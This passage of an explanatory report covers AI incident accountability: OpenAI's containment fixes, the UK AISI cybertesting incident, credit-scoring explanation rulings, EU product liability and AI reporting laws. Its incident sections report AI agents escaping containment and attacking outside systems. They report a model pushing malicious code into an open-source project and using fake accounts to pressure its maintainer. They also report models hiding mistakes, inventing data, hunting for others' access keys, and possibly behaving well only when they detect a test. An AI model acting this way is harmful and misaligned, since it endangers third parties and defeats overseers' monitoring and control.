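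| Promise in August | What OpenAI reported later | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate training and test computers | Training runs offline | OpenAI's own models attacked the containment |
| Build tools for halting tests | Control Room, and a halt within 35 seconds | OpenAI's own figure |
| Monitor agents' reasoning more widely | Already compulsory in August for its strongest models in training and tests that use tools | OpenAI ran the monitor on records from July |
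| Pass on warnings more reliably | A procedure for flagging and publishing incidents | Six older incidents published in September |

By its own account, OpenAI kept at least some of its promises within three months. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker. OpenAI wrote that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring after the incident, specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in it. Running the monitor on records of the same incident shows that it can detect this attack, but a new attack may look different.

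According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), another internal research model found a gap in the network controls of a restricted training environment on 20 September and escaped. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models, less than four weeks after publishing its plan. The escape showed that readers of the August report couldn't treat the problem as solved. It doesn't prove that the finished repairs were inadequate, because OpenAI had written in August that some of its systems still needed upgrading.

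The second failure also makes the purpose of the later changes clearer. A halt within 35 seconds addresses the switch that failed, and offline training goes further than the filtered connections in the August plan. OpenAI seems to have learned at least as much from the new escape as from its long investigation of the earlier one.

### The UK institute's test

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving AISI's research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. The agents had internet access from the start, and AISI had deliberately disabled some safety filters.

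Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK security body knew of no real-world harm.

AISI was in an unusual position because it was responsible for the test but was writing about models it hadn't built. It admitted mistakes. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had configured tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had assumed that the models didn't need explicit instructions to leave real people alone.

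OpenAI's agents had also been stuck on tasks they couldn't solve. Two organisations independently found agents in this situation, which makes it more plausible as a cause than either report would alone. Other testers can now check that their tasks have solutions and tell agents when to stop. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both incidents, and neither comparison shows how the same agents would have behaved on solvable tasks.

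In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute told it that the target was a real, unrelated person, which suggests that it didn't attack only because it took the target for part of the exercise. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. So a developer probably can't prevent this behaviour just by telling the model that the people are real.

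The institute also tested newer Claude models, which attacked less often. Of the four cases, this comes closest to an outside test of later versions of the model that failed. The result is encouraging but ambiguous, because the newer models also wrote more often that they were in a test, so they may behave better in general or only when they recognise a test.

Anthropic published its own account that month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It noted that the institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, but also called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Each organisation had a reason to stress the other's part in the incident, yet each was frank about its own. This makes both accounts more credible, though each organisation knew that the other had published or was going to.

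AISI could run new experiments because it had both the test and access to the model. METR had more records from the Hugging Face incident but couldn't use the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it for safety. METR could describe in detail what the agents did and what they wrote about it, but couldn't change the conditions to see whether the same model would do it again. To find out whether a repair works, an investigator needs to be able to run experiments on at least the repaired model.

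### The failures outsiders hear about

Users complained about flattery from OpenAI's model in 2025 and bad answers from Anthropic's before the companies explained these failures, and Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. Staying silent would have been difficult in all three cases. Anthropic noted that it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

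In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of a kind that outsiders otherwise miss. Fried and Sabin report that the oldest dated from October 2025. In one, models in training hid mistakes and invented missing historical data. In another, a model searched public websites for other people's access keys and made up a company's earnings when it couldn't find them. A customer who received invented figures might never have noticed, and so would have had no reason to ask for an explanation.

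Companies' reports on failures can't show how often AI systems fail or how often explanations lead to repairs, because some companies fix or ignore faults without reporting them. The companies that publish detailed reports may also be the most willing to make changes. Even so, a reader can often tell what a company did after a particular failure, and sometimes whether the failure happened again.

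OpenAI's new deadlines could make the sample more complete, because employees can flag incidents that no outsider has seen and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide not to publish them. But the company still decides which cases are simple, which need a longer investigation, and when legal or security concerns justify a delay. Outsiders can check whether it met the six-day deadline only if they learn when the employee flagged the incident.

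## Court cases and laws that require companies to explain

The companies decided most of what outsiders learned about the failures of 2025 and 2026. Courts and legislatures can limit that choice by giving people a right to an explanation or by penalizing companies that stay silent. The leading European case on the right to an explanation began with a phone contract for 10 euros a month.

### A refused phone contract

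A mobile phone company in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too weak. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, had produced the assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her how the assessment worked. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

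The credit agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the phone company's refusal. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), the Vienna court that later handled the case, thought this account was very probably untrue, because the phone company had drawn the opposite conclusion from the actual rating. CK couldn't tell whether the agency had described a different calculation from the one behind the rating it sold, or whether the phone company had misread a good score.

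Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. It gave the agency two weeks to explain the logic of the assessment or give adequate reasons why it couldn't. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK then asked the city of Vienna, which enforces such rulings, to step in. The city refused because it thought the agency had already explained enough, although the federal court had found that it hadn't. According to the Verwaltungsgericht Wien, the city had no power to reopen that question and should have set a daily fine until the agency complied. The case had reached a judgement but not a sanction, the last step in Kun's sequence.

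Before the Vienna court could enforce the order itself, it had to know exactly what information the agency had to give CK. It asked an expert, who said the agency had to disclose the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which other people would have received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Without that list, the agency could have sent CK any formula that happened to produce her score. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much of this information European law required the agency to disclose.

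### What the EU court decided

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice read this as a genuine right to an explanation, because people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand.

The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, which is close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A general description of how credit scoring works would not be enough, nor would a plausible reconstruction that names the wrong factors. A lender that copied a language model's stated reasoning into its refusal letters would take a considerable risk, because such reasoning often omits what changed the answer.

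The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that a company can't meet this requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, and that it must give an explanation even if its model is complicated. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough.

In the invented credit example, the bank could therefore send the applicant the two counterfactuals about income and postcode, but "Your income was too low" would probably not be enough. The judgment requires that the person can understand which of their data the company used, and that data included the address. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also understand how the company used the data. That reading is more sensible, because a list of three factors wouldn't tell the applicant that any two of them are enough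 for a loan.

A counterfactual is easier to read than a formula but harder to check. An applicant told that another 100 euros a month would have been enough has to trust the bank. The judgment's rule on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An expert working for the court could then compare the short explanation with the formula, even if the applicant never sees the formula. Austrian law had generally let companies refuse whenever a trade secret was involved, and the judges found this incompatible with the GDPR.

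The judges held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between CK's real profile and the one it had described to her. They didn't decide whether it had told her the truth.

### What happened afterwards

The ruling sent CK's case back to Vienna, more than five years after she had won a final order. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, that explanations had to address the individual case, and that it could fine agencies that didn't comply.

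In May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling to a credit agency in another person's case. The agency was probably the same one as in CK's case. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* doesn't name it, but both agencies merged with another company on 29 September 2021. The agency had denied making automated decisions and claimed that it held no specific scores for this person, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. It also pleaded trade secrets but never submitted the secret material, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the plea and gave the agency four weeks to explain, almost six and a half years after the person had complained in December 2018.

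Two Austrian rulings of 11 June 2026 limited what people can ask companies to explain. In one case, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal. The lower court had thought this possibility was enough to give him a right to know the logic involved. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), disagreed because nobody had established that the company had used the score to make a particular decision about him, or what effect it had on him.

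This makes some sense, since the right exists to help people contest decisions. But only the mail-order company may know whether it refused him automatically. A customer who doesn't see "pay by invoice" at the checkout might never suspect that a score was the reason. He may need evidence from the shop before he can get an explanation from the agency.

In the other ruling, the court held that general statistics aren't personal data merely because an agency uses them to calculate somebody's score, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. In the credit example, the applicant's 30 points would be personal data, but a repayment rate for everybody in postcode group B probably wouldn't. The court left open whether an agency might still have to disclose such figures when it explains the logic behind a score. An applicant would need them to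 argue that the postcode is a poor predictor.

German courts have been moving in the other direction. PPC Land reports that a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, to explain the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 per cent.

The Austrian courts ruled on what agencies must disclose, not on whether their formulas were good, so an agency can comply with all of these rulings and keep using a bad formula. Better explanations may lead people to contest more decisions, which could eventually give agencies a reason to improve their formulas, but there is no sign yet that this has happened.

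### When software is a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets no-fault rules for compensating people for damage caused by defective products. It covers products, including software and AI, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after December 9", but Reed Smith's overview *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that moved the cut-off by a day. Older products stay under the old rules, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. Lawyers will probably argue about which updates are substantial when a developer keeps retraining a chatbot.

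Suppose the pneumonia program from the earlier example misses a patient's pneumonia at the new hospital, and the patient's lungs are permanently damaged. The patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the X-ray and another doctor's reading of it. The court can then order the developer to disclose its relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. This might include the program's error rates at different hospitals.

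The directive makes it easier to prove the defect, or its link to the damage, in five situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction causes the damage during reasonably foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
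| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence. If the developer of the pneumonia program withholds its error rates, the patient can rely on a presumed defect without finding the hospital's tag or understanding the program. The presumption puts into law the penalty for silence from the earlier cost calculation. It also gives the developer a reason to find out why its program fails, because a developer who doesn't know can hardly rebut the presumption.

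The developer could also be tempted to keep fewer records. Reed Smith warns companies that the disclosure rules may expose even messages with their in-house lawyers, since many EU countries don't protect these as confidential. An engineer's frank email about the tag might help a claimant as much as an incident report would. But a developer that keeps no records has no evidence to defend itself with and will find the fault more slowly.

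The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so CK couldn't have used it against the credit agency, and neither could the refused loan applicant. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to obtain evidence in some of those cases.

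Many countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. This could be an important defence for AI developers, whose models often surprise them. Published incident reports should weaken it over time. After the reports from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew agents might attack outside systems when they get stuck on a task.

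### Fifteen countries with a law or a draft

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished.

| Progress in August 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
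| Early steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expecting to pass their laws in the autumn. The directive doesn't apply directly, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to sue the developer under the old national rules. Judges there should interpret those rules in line with the directive where they can, but they can't apply a presumption that the national law doesn't contain.

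The drafts also differ on evidence. In Covington's summary, Denmark would let courts order a company to compile existing information into a new document. Finland would let them decide only how the company presents material it already has, and wouldn't let them enforce this with fines. This could make a large difference in a case about AI. If a developer had logged millions of predictions but had no table of error rates by hospital, a Danish court could order it to make one, while a patient suing in Finland might receive the logs and have to pay an expert to analyse them.

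Finland's draft would also be more generous to claimants because it has no defence for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith notes that both Finland and Sweden use wording that may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. The directive doesn't clearly allow countries to vary that threshold, so the CJEU may have to decide whether they can.

### California's suit against OpenAI

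California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in at Hugging Face. He used much older kinds of law, accusing the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. He also alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the office subpoenaed details, OpenAI allegedly responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to describe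 all the incidents it knew about.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back almost a decade, as evidence that it could have foreseen the attack, and its assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments as evidence that it misled people. OpenAI has also said that it learned about its loss of control only after hearing of the attack from Hugging Face, which Bonta treats as proof that its monitoring was poor.

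OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases. It also said it was cooperating constructively with the Attorney General, and complained that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

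### Candour and silence in the California case

OpenAI's candour has very probably done it some harm. Its technical report revealed that staff had missed warnings in the weeks before the attack, and Bonta alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in those weeks. Without the report, he would have had to find this out through the subpoenas. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so California might well have investigated anyway, and silence would have looked worse.

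Disclosing only the number of incidents may hurt a company more than disclosing nothing or giving the details. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes it sound as if there had been 79 more like it. Some of the others may have been as minor as an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. Outsiders can't tell without the details, and OpenAI can't easily correct the impression while it withholds them.

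The penalty for losing is also very uncertain. Smalley reports that California wants 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay 200,000 dollars, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each Californian who relied on a misleading assurance as a violation, a million such people would bring the penalty to 2.5 billion dollars. California courts have counted violations broadly before. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at 1,250 dollars per violation. If the court counted broadly here, OpenAI could pay far more for its reassurances than for the incidents or anything it admitted about them.

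California is also seeking a court order against the practices, which might matter more than the money. Of Cranefield and Oren's four remedies, the order is closest to a guarantee that the failure won't happen again.

If OpenAI is right that all the major labs have this problem, some of them may have had similar incidents and avoided a lawsuit because the incidents never became public. Other AI companies could reasonably respond to this case by publishing less. They could also answer subpoenas more fully, since the alleged stonewalling takes up so much of the complaint's introduction.

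American aviation law handles this conflict differently. People who sue for damages after a crash can't use the NTSB's accident report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI would let investigators write frankly about causes and still let victims use the facts in court. It would work best with an independent investigator, because a company that writes its own report could put the embarrassing facts in the protected part.

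### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

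Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state law does this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can ask about incidents that a company hasn't reported, while the other two states mainly have to learn of such incidents from the company or a whistleblower.

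SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or bodily injury from stolen or altered models or from a loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of OpenAI's 80 incidents may therefore fall outside the definition, because they happened during testing and apparently injured nobody.

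A report under SB 53 also doesn't have to identify the cause of an incident or describe a repair. The developer needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. The public can't request the reports under the state's open records law, though the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. OpenAI's voluntary report on the Hugging Face incident is far more useful to an engineer at another company than such a summary is likely to be.

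The deadlines also don't help with undetected failures. Under SB 53, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring can fail to detect an incident and still comply with the deadline.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The developer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Of the laws compared here, this one connects accountability and repair most directly, because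 it requires the developer to report the incident, investigate the cause and correct the problem as part of the same duty.

### The AI Act's delayed rules

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This goes further than the GDPR by also covering decisions in which a human has the last word. For example, Article 86 still applies when a loan officer really weighs a credit score against other evidence, although the GDPR's rule on automated decisions may not.

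Articles 73 and 86 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed much of the Act through a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 for the package, with 174 abstentions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the package was in force. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scores, now start on 2 December 2027.

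According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Articles 73 and 86 are in the ninth chapter, so they appear to have kept their original date. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in a postponed section. A bank could therefore argue that no credit score counts as high-risk before December 2027, and it might well win. Until then, somebody refused a loan has a stronger claim under the GDPR and *Dun & Bradstreet*.

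Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Like the American state laws, this duty gives no direct help to people who want to know why a decision went against them.

### Liability without an explanation

Some people can win a case against a company without any explanation from it. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied. Air Canada refused because a page of its website that the chatbot had linked to said customers couldn't claim the reduction after the trip.

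In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

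Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Nobody established why the chatbot had given the wrong answer, whether it had told other customers the same thing, or which company had built it. Moffatt needed only a screenshot of the answer and the airline's rule to show that the answer was wrong.

The case is a good argument against making liability depend on explanations, but it was simple because the mistake was obvious. CK couldn't have won this way, because no web page listed a correct credit score to compare with the one given. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate one customer but not to correct the chatbot. At 650 dollars a case, an airline might find it cheaper to pay the few customers who sue than to have engineers look for the cause of the error, at least until newspapers report it.

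### Deployers without the developer's evidence

Air Canada was liable as a deployer, and deployers increasingly have to explain automated decisions as well as pay damages. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) ruled on an energy supplier that had refused a customer a contract because of an automated score. The score came from a credit agency, which datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* names as KSV1870. The authority found that neither company had properly explained the logic behind the score. It gave the agency four weeks to do so and prohibited it from calculating scores about this customer for automated decisions without consent.

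Neither company could have given a complete explanation alone. The supplier knew what score it required for a contract but not how the agency had calculated the customer's score, and the agency didn't necessarily know what the supplier would do with that score. CK had the same problem, since she needed to know both what score the agency had sent and why the phone company thought it was too low.

In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. One reason was that people would otherwise have to ask that company for the logic behind the score, which it generally doesn't have. Under the ruling, they can ask the agency directly.

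This solution works for credit agencies because they hold data about named people and sell a finished score. It works less well for a bank that runs another company's software on its own computers, or for a hospital whose chatbot uses a language model from a large AI company. The developer may have had nothing to do with the person affected, so the bank or hospital has to provide the explanation alone.

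Product liability law has a similar gap. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence the defendant has. If the patient with the damaged lungs sues the hospital but not the developer, the hospital can hand over the X-ray and the program's output, but not the training images in which the tag appeared.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to interpret and explain its output. But Article 13 has been postponed. If a court decided that Article 86 already applies, banks would owe their customers explanations for more than a year before developers had to give the banks the information they need.

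Deployers can protect themselves by contract in the meantime. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their supplier agreements give them access to the information they would need to defend a product liability claim. A large bank can probably insist on such access, but a small clinic that buys a standard chatbot subscription usually has to accept the developer's terms.

They can also collect some evidence themselves. A bank that can't see the formula behind a score can store every application, the score it received and the version of the software. If its contract allows, it can resubmit a refused application with a different postcode and give the applicant a faithful counterfactual explanation without the developer's help. But the bank has to run the test soon, because the developer may replace the software next month. The bank also can't use these methods to find out why the developer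 included the postcode, or whether the missed payments recorded in group B were real.
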